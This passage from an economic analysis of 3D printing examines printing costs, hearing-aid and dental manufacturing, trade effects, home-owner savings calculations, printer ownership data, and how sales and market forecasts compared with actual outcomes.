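Printing in metal costs even more. Baumers, Dickens and colleagues (2016), in *The cost of additive manufacturing*, measured costs of £2.39 and £6.18 per cubic centimetre on two kinds of industrial metal printer. At those rates, a part of 10 cubic centimetres, about two teaspoons, would cost about £24 on one and £62 on the other. The researchers concluded that the machines were too slow for high-volume manufacturing. They too found that printing has some economies of scale, which contradicts the flat line of Dickens's 2003 model.

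These figures all come from industrial machines, and desktop printers are much cheaper to run. If an owner counts only plastic and electricity, p can be as low as a few cents for a small object, though that does not show that a household saves money. For a business that also pays for staff and spoiled prints, p stays well above m.

### Where printing won

In the formula, n counts pieces of the same design. Printing has done best with products that sell in the millions although no two are alike. For these products n is 1, so moulding them would be impractical because every piece would need its own metal mould.

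The shell of an in-the-ear hearing aid has to fit one person's ear canal, and technicians used to make each one largely by hand. According to *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019), two Danish graduate students built a prototype scanner for the shells in 2001, a German firm introduced a printable material that was safe against the skin in 2002, and the manufacturer Phonak bought a suitable printer in 2005. Production went from nine steps to three (scan, model, print), and the industry switched in fewer than 500 days. The American company Starkey prints 98% of its hearing aids, according to a briefing from the US International Trade Commission (USITC).

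Freund and her co-authors write that nearly all hearing aids are now 3D printed, which is probably too broad. Many people wear models that sit behind the ear, and those have standard cases that can be made in a mould.

Hearing aids are also a small test of the abundance claim. The average price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by about 25% after 2007. Yet Freund and colleagues cite a finding by President Obama's science advisers that buyers still typically paid more than $2,300 for one. Most of the price had always gone toward electronics, fitting, and whatever margin six companies with 99% of the world market could charge, rather than the shell. Printing made the shell better and cheaper, and use of hearing aids among Americans over 70 with hearing loss rose from 26% to 32% between 2008 and 2013, but hearing aids remained far from free.

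Teeth, like ears, differ from person to person. In 2011 the German printer maker EOS told The Economist that one of its machines could make 450 different dental crowns in a day, while a dozen would be a good day's output for some craft producers. Clear aligners, the transparent trays that straighten teeth, are probably the largest success. Each patient wears a series of slightly different trays, each for a week or two. The best-known manufacturer, Align Technology, built its business on printing a model of the teeth for every stage and pressing a sheet of hot plastic over it. The printer makes the mould, which the factory uses only once. In both cases, printing outcompeted skilled handwork rather than mass production.

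Aircraft parts are different because every copy is identical. The LEAP engine, which powers many single-aisle airliners, contains 19 printed fuel nozzles. Its makers built 1,118 engines in 2018, which required about 21,000 nozzles, far more than most estimates of the break-even quantity. But *On the Economics of Additive Manufacturing* notes that the makers did not justify printing by a lower cost per part. The printed nozzle is one piece instead of 18, weighs less, and has internal cooling channels that keep fuel residue from clogging it. Airlines will pay for these improvements. The Economist estimated that making an airliner one kilogram lighter saves about $3,000 of fuel a year, and engineers at the aerospace group EADS had printed a titanium bracket 60% lighter than the machined version. Household items such as combs offer no comparable saving from being lighter.

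Print farms are the closest thing to a success in ordinary consumer goods. A desktop printer that sells for 1,899 yuan (roughly $270) and lasts 5,000 hours costs about five cents an hour to own, against $4.39 for the machine in Nottingham. The desktop printer is slower and makes simpler parts, but a farm can easily afford to add more of them. If this brings the printed piece in the earlier example down from $3 to $1, the break-even quantity rises from 4,000 to 20,000. That is enough for many toys, ornaments and phone stands, and a farm can drop a design that doesn't sell without having paid for a mould.

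The farms have their own economies of scale, though. A technician can look after many machines, a large buyer pays less for plastic, and a farm with plenty of orders rarely has idle printers. Anderson and The Economist were right that a producer no longer needs a long run of one design. They said less about the advantages of a big plant, which remain even when every item it makes is different. These advantages help explain why one Chinese business, the country's largest farm, has 15,000 printers, rather than 15,000 households each owning one.

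### Trade after hearing aids moved to printing

If printing had removed the advantage of large factories, goods would travel less, because people would make them near where they use them. Some economists expected this. ING (2017), the research arm of the Dutch bank, calculated that printers would make half of all manufactured goods by 2060 if investment in them kept growing at its current rate, and by 2040 if it doubled every five years. World trade would shrink by almost a quarter in the slower scenario and by two-fifths in the faster one. Both scenarios depended on high-speed printing becoming economical for mass production, which had not happened.

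Hearing aids offered a way to check, because an entire industry had changed its method at about the same time. In their 2019 working paper, Freund and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They took exports by 117 countries from 1995 to 2016 and asked whether hearing aids pulled away from comparable products after 2007, the year in which they judged that printing had become widespread. Their equation is

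ln(exports) = γ + δ + β × H + error

Here γ is a constant for each country and product, which accounts for Denmark always having exported many hearing aids. δ is a constant for each country and year, which accounts for events that affect all of a country's exports, such as a recession. H is 1 for hearing aids from 2007 onwards and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth. The preferred comparison group was other high-tech instruments, such as microscopes and lasers.

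The regression gave a β of 0.456, which means hearing aid exports were about 58% higher than the comparison products would suggest (e^0.456 ≈ 1.58). The standard error of 0.157 gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16% to 115%, so the size of the increase is uncertain but the direction looks clear. Wider comparison groups gave estimates of up to 78%, and the same calculation for imports gave 104%. Every hearing aid one country exports is another country's import, but the regression counts each country equally and far more countries buy hearing aids than make them, so neither the export nor the import figure measures the growth of total trade.

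The weak point is that the study has only one treated product, so β would also include the effect of anything else that happened to hearing aids after 2007, such as many buyers' switch to slim behind-the-ear models in those years. A second method deals with part of this problem. For each of 33 countries that had exported hearing aids throughout the period, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the country's other instrument exports that had followed the same path before the change. By 2016 exports of hearing aids were about 56% above this mix, close to the earlier estimate. The researchers then repeated the exercise 5,000 times, pretending that other products had switched to printing. About 12% of these fake switches produced an effect at least as large. Economists usually want that figure below 5%, so the evidence for exports is only suggestive. The result for imports,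 a rise of 77%, passed the test easily.

The published version, *Is 3D printing a threat to global trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2022), is stronger because it uses the different dates at which individual producers adopted printing. It puts the rise in exports at roughly 80% and reports no sign that production had moved closer to customers. Denmark, Switzerland and Singapore, which had adopted printing early, were still the main exporters, though China, Mexico and Vietnam had gained ground. Dental crowns followed a similar pattern. The British firm Renishaw prints them in metal and ships them to laboratories around Europe, where technicians add the porcelain.

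Hearing aids are small, light and valuable, so they are cheap to ship. The 2019 paper therefore also covered 35 other groups of partly printable products. Their exports rose by only about 6% more than those of similar goods, and the gain was smaller for heavier products. Imports of the heaviest ones, mainly machinery, fell. The data for these groups are much rougher than those for hearing aids. One group contains 144 glass products, from laboratory flasks to imitation coral, and the researchers had to assume that printing reached all of them in 2007. Still, the finding on weight makes sense, and if printing does shorten supply chains, it will probably start with bulky goods. The boost to trade could be short-lived if printers become more accessible to local producers or consumers, according to UC San Diego's press release about the study, *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on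 Global Trade*.

The OECD's *3D printing and International Trade* supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. It links about $14,000 of extra printer imports to $3.3 million of extra exports of printable goods. A few printers can't make that many goods. More likely, countries with growing factories buy more of all kinds of machines, including printers.

### Printing's share of world manufacturing

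By August 2021 ING had cut its forecast of 3D printing's share of manufacturing in 2040 from a possible 50% to about 5%, and the expected loss of trade to 4.5%. Its economists estimated that printing then made up 0.1% of world manufacturing. They had read the hearing-aid study and accepted that printing does not always bring production closer to the customer. They also wrote that printing could not compete for uniform products such as bottles and plugs, and that industry experts did not expect this to change soon.

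3D printing's share of manufacturing is not much higher now. Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* (2026) puts the industry's 2025 revenue at $24.2 billion. That is about 0.14% of the value added by all manufacturing in 2024, which was $16.83 trillion according to World Bank data relayed by the logistics software company Cargoson.

This ratio is rough. The revenue includes printers, software and materials as well as printed goods, and it doesn't subtract the cost of inputs, as value added does. Both make the share look too big. But the revenue probably misses much of what companies print for their own products, such as hearing-aid shells. Printing services alone, which make up 48% of the revenue, come to 0.07%. *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* reports a different total, $16 billion, which would give just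 under 0.1%. NIST's *Additive Manufacturing* gives an older, stricter estimate of 0.01%, which counts only the value added in making printed goods.

All of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the end of economies of scale. Wohlers Associates reports that 3D printing grew 10.9% in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate and manufacturing as a whole grows 2% a year, printing's share will be about 0.5% in 2040. To reach even ING's reduced forecast of 5%, printing would have to outgrow the rest of manufacturing by about 27% a year until then.

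## What households could save and what owners make

A household saves money by printing an object if that costs less than buying it in a shop, even if a factory can make it for much less. The shop price also covers packaging, transport, rent and profits, so a comb that costs pennies to mould may sell for several dollars, and someone who prints one for a dollar saves money. This is the best economic argument for home manufacturing, and engineers at Michigan Technological University (Michigan Tech) tried to estimate the savings.

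### Twenty things from Thingiverse

In *Life-cycle economic analysis of distributed manufacturing with open-source 3-D printers* (2013), Wittbrodt, Pearce and colleagues compared the cost of printing 20 household products on a RepRap 3D printer with the cost of buying them. The products included phone accessories, a garlic press, a showerhead and a spoon holder, according to Michigan Tech's *Make It Yourself and Save—a Lot—with 3D Printers*. The designs came from Thingiverse, a website where people share printable models. The researchers measured the time, electricity and plastic needed to print each product, and looked up the lowest and highest prices of similar products on Google Shopping. Printing all 20 cost $18 and took 25 hours, while buying them would have cost between $312 and $1,944.

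The researchers assumed that a household would print only these 20 products in a year. It would then save between $294 and $1,926, which they rounded to $300 and $2,000. They estimated that these savings would cover the cost of the printer in four months to two years, which implies a price of about $600. They called the RepRap "an economically attractive investment for the average U.S. household already" and predicted that open-source printers would reach the mass market. Joshua Pearce, who led the group, went further and said that free designs and more printers were creating "enormous potential wealth for everyone" (The Register, 2013).

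Some of the assumptions lowered the estimated savings. The shop prices left out shipping, the researchers had picked fairly cheap products, and a machine that runs for 25 hours a year is idle more than 99% of the time. The 20 designs were also less than 0.04% of those available.

Critics objected that ordinary people couldn't build a RepRap. In an interview, Open Source Ecology's *Limits to Distributed Manufacturing*, Pearce said his group had therefore repeated the study with a LulzBot, a printer that comes ready-made. *Emergence of home manufacturing in the developed world* (Petersen and Pearce, 2017) describes how someone relatively unfamiliar with 3D printing made 26 common products, and again compares them with cheap and expensive commercial versions. That person was Emily Petersen herself, who printed about one product a week. Pearce summed up the outcome as "same results". In Michigan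 Tech's *Just Press Print* (2017), Petersen said she had managed to fix any problems and make everything "relatively easily", and took this as a sign that the average American could do the same.

That deals with the objection about assembly. It is weaker evidence about the average American, since Petersen was only one person, co-authored the paper, and could ask a 3D printing specialist for help.

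### The same calculation with the owner's time included

The researchers started with things a printer could make, rather than things a household needs, and looked for equivalents in the shops. *Print These 20 Things You Don't Really Need*, an article about the 2013 study, points out that the list included a pierogi mould, a jewellery organiser, a key hanger and several iPhone cases, docks and stands. A family that would never have bought a pierogi mould doesn't save the shop price by printing one. If the family would have paid at most $2 for a mould, and printing it costs 90 cents, it is about a dollar better off.

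Pearce's group could reply that there were plenty of other designs to choose from, and that the savings were larger on expensive items such as customised orthotics. But families don't need more things just because more designs are available. If 20 designs were less than 0.04% of the total, there were more than 50,000 in 2013. By 2025 a single website had 2.6 million, about fifty times as many, and household needs had not grown to match.

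The shop prices are another weak point. At the top of the range, the 20 products cost an average of $97 each. Since they include items as simple as a phone stand, a few expensive products must account for much of the total. Even at the bottom of the range, the average is $15.60. When the technology site Slashdot posted *Study Finds 3D Printers Pay For Themselves In Under a Year* (2013), one reader replied that an iPhone case from China cost $3.50 with free shipping. Both that case and a printed one may be worse than the case priced in the study.

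An owner's saving on one item is

saving = P − c/(1 − f) − w × t

Here P is the price of the item the household would otherwise have bought, c is the cost of plastic and electricity for one attempt, and f is the share of attempts that fail. The owner values an hour at w and spends t hours on each finished item. Michigan Tech's figure of $18 for 25 hours of printing excludes the owner's time, which is equivalent to setting w to zero.

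Suppose, as an illustration, that one print in ten fails and that a phone case takes half an hour of the owner's time, which covers finding and preparing the file, cleaning up the print and a share of the printer's upkeep. Suppose also that the owner values this time at a modest $10 an hour. Plastic and electricity cost 90 cents per attempt, the average in the 2013 study, or $1 per successful print.

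| Illustrative phone case | If the alternative costs $15.60 | If the alternative costs $3.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic and electricity | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Saving before counting time | $14.60 | $2.50 |
| Half an hour of the owner's time | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Saving after counting time | $9.60 | −$2.50 |

At the higher price the owner still saves money, but printing 20 such items a year would take about three years to pay for a $600 printer. At $3.50 the owner loses money on every case and would gain only by spending less than 15 minutes on each. Designing the case from scratch would take three hours at the computer and add another $30 to the cost.

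Printers have become cheaper since 2013, which helps Pearce's case. A $270 printer would pay for itself in about 17 months at the higher price, if the family would otherwise have bought all 20 things. If the family would have bought only five of them, recovering the cost would take more than five years, and many owners will want a new printer before then.

The most debatable number is the $10 an hour. *Understanding the Challenges of OpenSCAD Users for 3D Printing* (2024) studied people who design objects by writing code in OpenSCAD. Seven of them said that they enjoyed making things, and especially having the physical result. For them the time isn't a cost. Whether home printing is a good deal can therefore depend on whether the owner enjoys it, even when prices are the same.

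Open Source Ecology's interviewer asked Pearce why so few people were taking advantage of the savings. He replied that most users were still engineers, although schools and libraries were adding printers. He said printing needed more machines, more good designs and "more trust in them", and he thought MakerBot's move away from open source had slowed progress. His group was working on a camera system to correct printing errors as they happened. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that the average household could not yet get the savings.

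### What people wanted from a home printer

A 2014 study by Shewbridge, Hurst and Kane started with households instead of printable designs. *3D Printing: Non Experts to Design and Fabricate Objects*, a review by University of Auckland student Suraj Ranjit, describes the study. Ten households, 28 people in all, kept a fake printer at home for a month. It was a box that came with decorating paper, index cards for writing down ideas, and a camera for photographing things they wanted to print. The researchers used a fake printer because the limits of a real one might have narrowed people's ideas.

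Of the objects people asked for, 81% were replicas of existing things, often meant to replace an item or complete a set. Another 15% were modified versions, and only 4% were new designs. Most of the objects were ordinary household goods, but people often wanted them in wood and metal, or plastic and metal, and many of the designs had moving parts for electronic devices.

So these families did want a printer that could replace some of their shopping, which partly supports the forecasters. But they imagined something like Gershenfeld's personal fabricator, and a desktop printer can make few of the things they wanted. The 81% may be a little high, because the researchers began by suggesting tasks, including a group about replacing and repairing things.

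Hudson (2016), in *Understanding and Supporting Newcomers to 3D Modelling and Digital Fabrication*, studied people who used real printers. He interviewed 18 newcomers who had tried 3D printing at libraries, schools and a university, along with nine people who ran the printers there and five experts. Eight of the newcomers had made something artistic, six had made novelties such as figurines, and five had made personalised gifts. Five had made something useful, such as a holder that stopped a father's medicine cups from tipping over. (Some people had made several kinds of object.)

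They had trouble at every stage. Between them they mentioned 33 pieces of 3D software. In 11 of the 18 interviews, people talked about downloading a ready-made model. Hudson found this was popular with those frustrated by the software, but the downloads were hard to customise. Newcomers succeeded only with help from the staff, who had no formal training in 3D printing and sometimes had to call in an expert.

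Hudson interviewed beginners he found at public print centres. Even those who got the object they wanted were unlikely to print anything else for a while, and they weren't ready to buy a printer. One man with no interest in the machinery wanted it to be "a black box that's just a service". Hudson would have missed most people who already had a printer at home, so his interviews are better evidence about why other people had not bought one.

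Wade, Garland and Underwood (2017), in *Challenges of 3D printing for home users*, likewise concluded that both the software and the printers required professional understanding and training. Experience helps but doesn't remove the problem. Six of the OpenSCAD users had trouble with clearances, the small gaps that allow one part to fit into another. Four said they could check a design only by printing it. Each part that doesn't fit means using more plastic and waiting for another print.

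### Easier printers after 2022

Difficult modelling, expensive materials and low success rates held back home printing for years, Cheng writes in *Creality's Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat*. In May 2022 Bambu Lab launched the X1, which brought faster, multi-colour printing to consumers, and other companies followed. The 2025 share prospectus of its rival Creality, one of the largest Chinese printer makers, lists a top speed of 600 millimetres a second, up to 16 colours, and AI that detects faults during a print, 3D Printing Industry reported. Many printers now calibrate themselves, a job that RepRap builders did by hand with callipers.

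Newer software also lets owners pick a model from an online library made for their printer and send it straight to the machine, so many never open a design program. Those who want an original design can use AI tools to help produce the model and prepare it for printing.

In the formula, automatic calibration and fault detection reduce f, the share of prints that fail, and libraries and AI tools reduce t, the owner's time. Higher speed matters less than it seems to, because the owner can do something else while the printer works. Multi-colour printing mainly makes toys and ornaments look better. None of these improvements lets a home printer make the wood and metal objects that Shewbridge's households asked for. They also don't change the $3.50 price of a bought phone case, which limits how much an owner can save by printing one.

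Buyers were willing to pay for convenience. The average price of a Creality printer rose from 1,306 yuan in 2022 to 2,404 yuan in 2025, yet Cheng says the company lost customers because it competed on price for too long. Its yearly sales fell from 842,000 printers to 742,000 over the same period, while entry-level shipments across the industry rose 26% in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware. Effort probably put people off at least as much as price did. Bowyer made the same point when he blamed the slow spread of printers on a lack of skill.

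### Who owns a printer and what they print

The consultancy that Creality hired for its prospectus estimated that people owned 15.8 million consumer 3D printers worldwide in 2024 and would own 40.4 million by 2029. The world has more than two billion households, so even if every printer were in a different home, fewer than 1% of households would have had one in 2024 and about 2% would have one in 2029. The true share is lower because some people own several printers, and Fabbaloo's *App Download Data Suggests Sharp Increase in Bambu Lab 3D Printer Sales* notes that a large share of Bambu Lab's machines go to print farms. Ownership must be higher than this average in rich countries, but a worldwide total can't show how much higher.

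Even people with the right skills often don't own a 3D printer. In RenderHub's *Do You Own A 3D Printer?*, a poll on a website for 3D artists, 14% of 1,214 respondents owned a printer and 44% didn't plan to get one. Respondents chose to answer, and many can already make 3D models, so ownership among the general public is probably well below 14%.

The largest set of figures on what owners do comes from Bambu Lab, which has an interest in showing that people use its printers. *Bambu Lab Says 2025 Was a Breakout Year* reports that MakerWorld, the company's model library, had about 10 million monthly users and 2.6 million original models. About 4,000 of those models, or one in every 650, had been printed more than 1,000 times each. Users printed for more than 290 million hours during the year, and 83% were still downloading and printing a year after buying their machine, according to 3D Printing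 Industry. Hudson's newcomers, by contrast, made one thing and stopped, but people who buy a printer are keener to begin with, and the machines had become much easier to use.

Just 0.3% of monthly users did over a quarter of the printing. This group of more than 30,000 people averaged at least seven hours a day, or about 77 million hours a year in total. Bambu Lab had shipped 2.1 million printers by the end of 2024, so its machines averaged less than 140 hours each, and even less if 2025 sales are included. This may still be several times the 25 hours that Wittbrodt and colleagues assumed, so they were right to call that assumption conservative.

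Whether those hours replaced any shopping depends on what people made. The popular categories on MakerWorld include holders, organisers, decorations, tools, hobby projects and cosplay props. A drawer organiser may well replace one from a shop, but a cosplay helmet usually replaces nothing, or a helmet the owner would have spent an evening making from cardboard and glue. In a survey by Filamentive (2025), a British seller of printing plastic, 46% of respondents gave hobby and creative projects as their use, though the survey had only a little over 100 responses, some of them from schools and print farms.

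Repairs are where a home printer can save the most money. Several of the OpenSCAD users printed parts to mend other objects, and people in Hudson's study replaced missing board-game pieces. Shops often don't sell the broken part, so the alternative is to buy a whole new product, and P is large. A printed clip that keeps an old vacuum cleaner working saves the price of a new one, which is closer to Bowyer's dream than most of what people print. But a household doesn't need many such repairs in a year.

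Some owners earn money by printing for other people. In *Open-source, self-replicating 3-D printer factory for small-business manufacturing*, Laplume, Anzalone and Pearce (2015) calculated that an individual can make an unusually high return on a printer only by printing for others, because one household can't keep the machine busy. Wittbrodt, for example, told Good Morning America's *Printing Keychains and Shower Heads* in 2013 that he had used about ten pounds of plastic on things like key chains, giant Lego figures and trinkets for his girlfriend, and that he was selling iPhone cases "like there's no tomorrow".

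For most owners, then, the printer has provided a hobby, a way to mend things and sometimes a side business, but has replaced only a few purchases. The people who bought Wittbrodt's phone cases were still buying from a manufacturer, though a smaller one. Even if every family could save the full $2,000 a year in the 2013 study, they would still have to pay for housing, food, transport and medical care.

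## Forecasts of sales and market size

Few of the people who expected a 3D printer in every home said how many households would buy one, or by when. Market-research firms gave numbers and dates for printer sales, so their forecasts are much easier to check. Gartner, an American technology advisory firm, published several successive forecasts, which also show how its analysts reacted as sales figures came in.

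### Gartner's sales forecasts

In August 2014, Gartner (2014) judged that consumer 3D printing was five to ten years from mainstream adoption. Pete Basiliere, a research vice president there, thought printers costing a few hundred dollars were still too expensive for most people. He also thought the hype about home use hid how complicated the software, machines and materials were.

Two months later Gartner (2014) forecast that world shipments would double from 108,151 printers in 2014 to 217,350 in 2015, then more than double every year and pass 2.3 million in 2018. Basiliere admitted that these numbers might seem radical, but pointed out that 2.3 million was a small fraction of what consumers, businesses and governments might eventually buy, so the forecast doesn't contradict the earlier statement. He did expect much of the growth to come from consumers buying machines for less than $1,000.

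Gartner (2015) forecast 5.6 million printers in 2019, and Gartner (2016) forecast 6.7 million in 2020. Both forecasts came after attention had peaked, so they are evidence of how long analysts kept expecting rapid doubling, not of what people believed at the height of the boom.

No single count covers the whole decade. The best one for the early years is from Wohlers Associates, which counted desktop printers costing less than $5,000. It found 163,999 sales in 2014 and 278,385 in 2015, according to TechCentral.ie's *Sales of desktop 3D printers explode, growing nearly 70%* (2016). Digital Engineering's *Wohlers 2017 Report on 3D Printing Industry Points to Softened Growth* reports growth of 49.4% in 2016, which implies about 416,000 sales that year. Fabbaloo gives 528,952 for 2017, a rise of 27%. The growth rate then fell sharply in 2018, according to Wohlers Associates' *Wohlers Report 2019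 Details Striking Range of Developments in Additive Manufacturing Worldwide* (2019), so sales that year were probably between 530,000 and 670,000.

China Insights Consultancy (CIC), the firm that Creality hired for its share prospectus, provides figures for later years. 国金 (2025), a Chinese securities firm, cites CIC's estimate that makers shipped 4.1 million consumer printers in 2024, after growth of 10% a year since 2020. That implies about 2.8 million in 2020 (4.1 ÷ 1.1⁴). As a rough check, the prospectus's industry chapter, *行業概覽* (2026), reports that buyers spent about $1 billion on printers in 2020 at an average price of $350, which comes to about 2.9 million machines.

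| Forecast made in | Target year | Printers forecast | Printers shipped that year | Year shipments reached the forecast level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 217,350 | 219,168 | 2015, on time |
| 2014 | 2018 | 2.3 million | 530,000 to 670,000 | 2019 or 2020, one or two years late |
| 2015 (after the peak) | 2019 | 5.6 million | Probably under 2.8 million | 2025 or 2026, six or seven years late |
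| 2016 (after the peak) | 2020 | 6.7 million | About 2.8 million | Probably 2026, six years late |

The 219,168 in the first row is Gartner's own later count. Gartner's totals include industrial machines, which Wohlers Associates' desktop figures leave out, but this hardly affects the comparison. CONTEXT's *Global Desktop 3D Printer Market Rises +27% in 2016* found that only 7,726 of the 217,073 printers shipped in the first nine months of 2016 were industrial or professional machines.

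Chinese customs data offer a check on the later rows. According to *Asia AM Watch*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, China exported about 535,000 3D printers in 2017 and 5.03 million in 2025. The annual growth rate was therefore

(5,030,000 / 535,000)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 32%

At that rate, exports double about every two and a half years, whereas Gartner had expected shipments to double in less than a year. Exports surged in 2020 and 2021, fell in 2022 and recovered strongly from 2023.

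Exports leave out printers that Chinese buyers kept at home and those that other countries made, so world sales may already have passed 5.6 million in 2025. China exported another 2.46 million in the first four months of 2026 and had reached 3.62 million by the end of June. If the second half of the year only matches the first, exports alone will come to 7.2 million. (The growth rates reported for those two periods, 45% and 90%, can't both be right unless exports collapsed in May and June 2025.)

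The second row is the least certain because it combines counts from two sources. China's exports in 2017 were slightly larger than Wohlers Associates' figure for the whole world, even though American, European and Taiwanese firms were also selling printers. Either Wohlers missed some cheap machines or customs officials included products that Wohlers did not. Part of the apparent jump from about 600,000 printers in 2018 to 2.8 million in 2020 must come from this change of source. The jump still suggests that CONTEXT's 2015 projection of more than a million printers a year by 2019 was about right.

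Gartner's August 2014 forecast was for mainstream use by 2024 at the latest. In *消费级3D打印行业专题*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided CIC's estimate of 15.8 million printers in use by the 860 million households in China, the United States and Europe, and got 1.8%. This overstates the share of households with a printer, because some printers are outside these homes or share one with another printer. Gartner did not specify what share would count as mainstream, but 1.8% is too low for any ordinary meaning of the word.

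CIC's figure of 15.8 million printers in use is uncertain. Cheng reports that Creality shipped 4.4 million printers from 2020 to 2024, or 27.9% of the total, so the whole industry must have shipped about 15.8 million in those five years. CIC therefore seems to have assumed that a printer lasts about five years, but many people stop using theirs sooner, and some old RepRaps still work.

### Why the forecast for 2015 was so accurate

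Gartner's forecast for 2015 was within 1% of its later count. Sales are easier to forecast one year ahead than three because much of what will determine them has already happened. By October 2014 manufacturers had chosen most of the models they would sell in 2015, and analysts could ask them about orders and prices.

Errors in a growth rate also have little time to build up in one year. If a forecaster expects sales to grow at rate f and they actually grow at rate g, then after n years the forecast is too high by a factor of

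((1 + f) / (1 + g))ⁿ

Sales had to grow by about 120% a year to rise from 217,350 printers to 2.3 million in three years. If they grew by 32% a year instead, the forecast would be 1.7 times too high after one year, 2.8 times after two and 4.6 times after three. The forecast for 2018 turned out to be between 3.4 and 4.3 times too high. A small part of that range reflects differences between the counts, but an exact starting figure clearly did not make the forecasts for later years accurate.

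The first forecast was also partly lucky. In September 2015, Gartner raised its estimate for the year to 244,533 printers, which was 12% too high, so the forecast it had made a year earlier was more accurate. The accuracy of that first forecast also depends on whose count is used, since it was 22% below Wohlers Associates' count of 278,385.

Gartner's sales forecast was also right for the wrong reason. Gartner had expected consumers to drive sales of cheap printers, but in 2015 it reported that schools and universities, not households, accounted for most of the growth. A year earlier it had predicted that classroom 3D printing would take more than ten years to reach mainstream use. Digital Engineering reported that Terry Wohlers, the head of Wohlers Associates, also believed few consumers were buying the consumer models. The household demand that was supposed to raise sales into the millions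 had barely started. A school may buy a printer or two for a workshop, but it has no reason to buy twice as many every year.

In October 2016 Gartner also overestimated shipments for the current year, expecting them to rise 108% to 455,772. The research firm IDC found growth of 29%, according to Wirth Consulting's *Worldwide 3D-Printer Shipments Up 29 Percent in 2016, According to IDC*, and IT-Online's *Desktop 3D printers lead sector growth* (2017) gives CONTEXT's figure as just over 32%. Wohlers Associates found growth of 49.4% for desktop machines, still less than half of what Gartner expected. If Gartner's count for 2015 had grown at these rates, shipments in 2016 would have been between 283,000 and 327,000 printers.

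### The slowdown in 2012

A warning of slower growth came before any of these forecasts. In May 2013, Wohlers Associates' press release *Wohlers Report 2013 Reveals Continued Growth in 3D Printing and Additive Manufacturing* reported that sales of personal printers had grown by an average of 346% a year from 2008 to 2011, but by only about 46.3% in 2012. The firm mentioned the slowdown in the release's subtitle. Attention to home printing was still rising at the time, before will.i.am appeared at CES for 3D Systems.

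Growth of 346% means that sales more than quadruple in a year. That is possible only while sales are tiny, as they were for the first RepRaps. The press release also described the buyers as mostly hobbyists, do-it-yourselfers, engineering students and educational institutions, and the number of such buyers was limited.

If sales had grown from Wohlers Associates' 2014 count of 163,999 at the 2012 rate of 46.3% a year, they would have reached about 750,000 in 2018 (163,999 × 1.463⁴). That is slightly above actual sales, but only a third of Gartner's forecast.

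When growth can fall from 346% to 46% in a single year, nobody can predict it well enough to compound it over four years. Gartner's press release gave a single number for 2018, but it should have given a range, perhaps from a few hundred thousand printers to a few million. An analyst in late 2014 could still reasonably have seen 2012 as a pause, and growth did recover. Wohlers Associates found growth of 69.7% for 2015, and Gartner's count doubled that year.

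### McKinsey's half a trillion dollars

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, estimated in *Disruptive technologies* (2013) that 3D printing could have an economic impact of $230 billion to $550 billion a year by 2025. It attributed the largest part, $100 billion to $300 billion, to consumers.

McKinsey based its consumer figure on products that looked fairly easy to print, such as toys, jewellery, footwear, ceramics and simple clothing. It expected people to spend $4 trillion a year on these products by 2025. It then assumed that consumers would print 5% to 10% of them, at home, in a local shop or through an online service, and save 35% to 60% of the retail price. Those savings come to between $70 billion (4 trillion × 0.05 × 0.35) and $240 billion (4 trillion × 0.10 × 0.60). The rest of the consumer figure was the value of having products made to one's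 own taste.

The 5% to 10% share is the weak step in McKinsey's estimate. McKinsey could not have measured it, since people were printing almost none of these things in 2013. Even a share that sounds cautious gives a huge sum when the total is $4 trillion, as 1% would be $40 billion. Creality's prospectus made a similar argument in 2026. According to *行業概覽*, 1% of the world's consumer-goods manufacturing would be a potential market of hundreds of billions of dollars.

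Some readers mistook McKinsey's estimate of economic impact for a forecast of sales. In 2016 ARK Invest, an American investment firm, wrote that McKinsey expected the market to "explode from $5.2 billion today" to between $180 billion and $490 billion by 2025. The $5.2 billion is revenue, the money companies receive for printers, materials and services. Economic impact is the benefit to everyone, including savings that no company receives as revenue. If someone prints a $15.60 phone case with 90 cents' worth of plastic and electricity, the impact is $14.70 before counting the owner's time, but suppliers receive only the 90 cents.

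McKinsey's $230 billion is therefore not comparable with the industry's 2025 revenue of $24.2 billion, but the consumer part can be tested in another way. Suppose people had 20 million desktop printers in 2025 and each saved its owner $2,000, the top of Michigan Tech's range. The total would be $40 billion, less than half of McKinsey's lowest figure, and nearly all owners save far less than $2,000. Buying printed goods from other people does not make up the difference, since *行業概覽* puts world sales of finished products from consumer printers at under $1 billion in 2024.

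The other $130 billion to $250 billion was supposed to come from industry. That is harder to rule out, because a printed fuel nozzle can save an airline much more than it costs. But for the forecast to be right, the benefits would have to be at least five times total customer spending on 3D printing. The best aircraft parts may meet that standard, but it is hard to believe that the prototypes, models and spare parts that make up so much of the rest do too.

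### Forecasts of revenue that were too low

Forecasts for the whole industry were much more modest, and several turned out too low. In the 2013 announcement that reported the slowdown, Wohlers Associates predicted that revenue from 3D printing would reach $4 billion in 2015, nearly $6 billion in 2017 and $10.8 billion in 2021.

The industry passed all three levels early. Wohlers Associates put revenue above $5.1 billion in 2015 (*Wohlers Report 2016 Published*, 2016) and at $6.063 billion in 2016 (*Wohlers Report 2017 Shows Vibrant New Business Activity in 3D Printing*, 2017). Revenue grew another 21% in 2017, and the firm now describes growth before the pandemic as above 20% a year. If revenue grew 20% in both 2018 and 2019, and then 7.5% in 2020 (*New Wohlers Report 2021 Finds 7.5% Growth in Additive*, 2021), it would have reached about $11.4 billion in 2020, more than the forecast for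 2021.

Vicari, an analyst at Lux Research, was also too cautious. In 2014 he expected sales of materials, printers and parts to total $12 billion in 2025.

| Forecast made in | What it covered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Industry revenue in 2015 | $4 billion | Over $5.1 billion |
| 2013 | Industry revenue in 2017 | Nearly $6 billion | About $7.3 billion |
| 2013 | Industry revenue in 2021 | $10.8 billion | At least $11.4 billion by 2020 |
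| 2014 | Materials, printers and parts in 2025 | $12 billion | $16 billion or $24.2 billion |
| 2014 | Spending on printers in 2018 | $13.4 billion | About $6.3 billion in 2025 |
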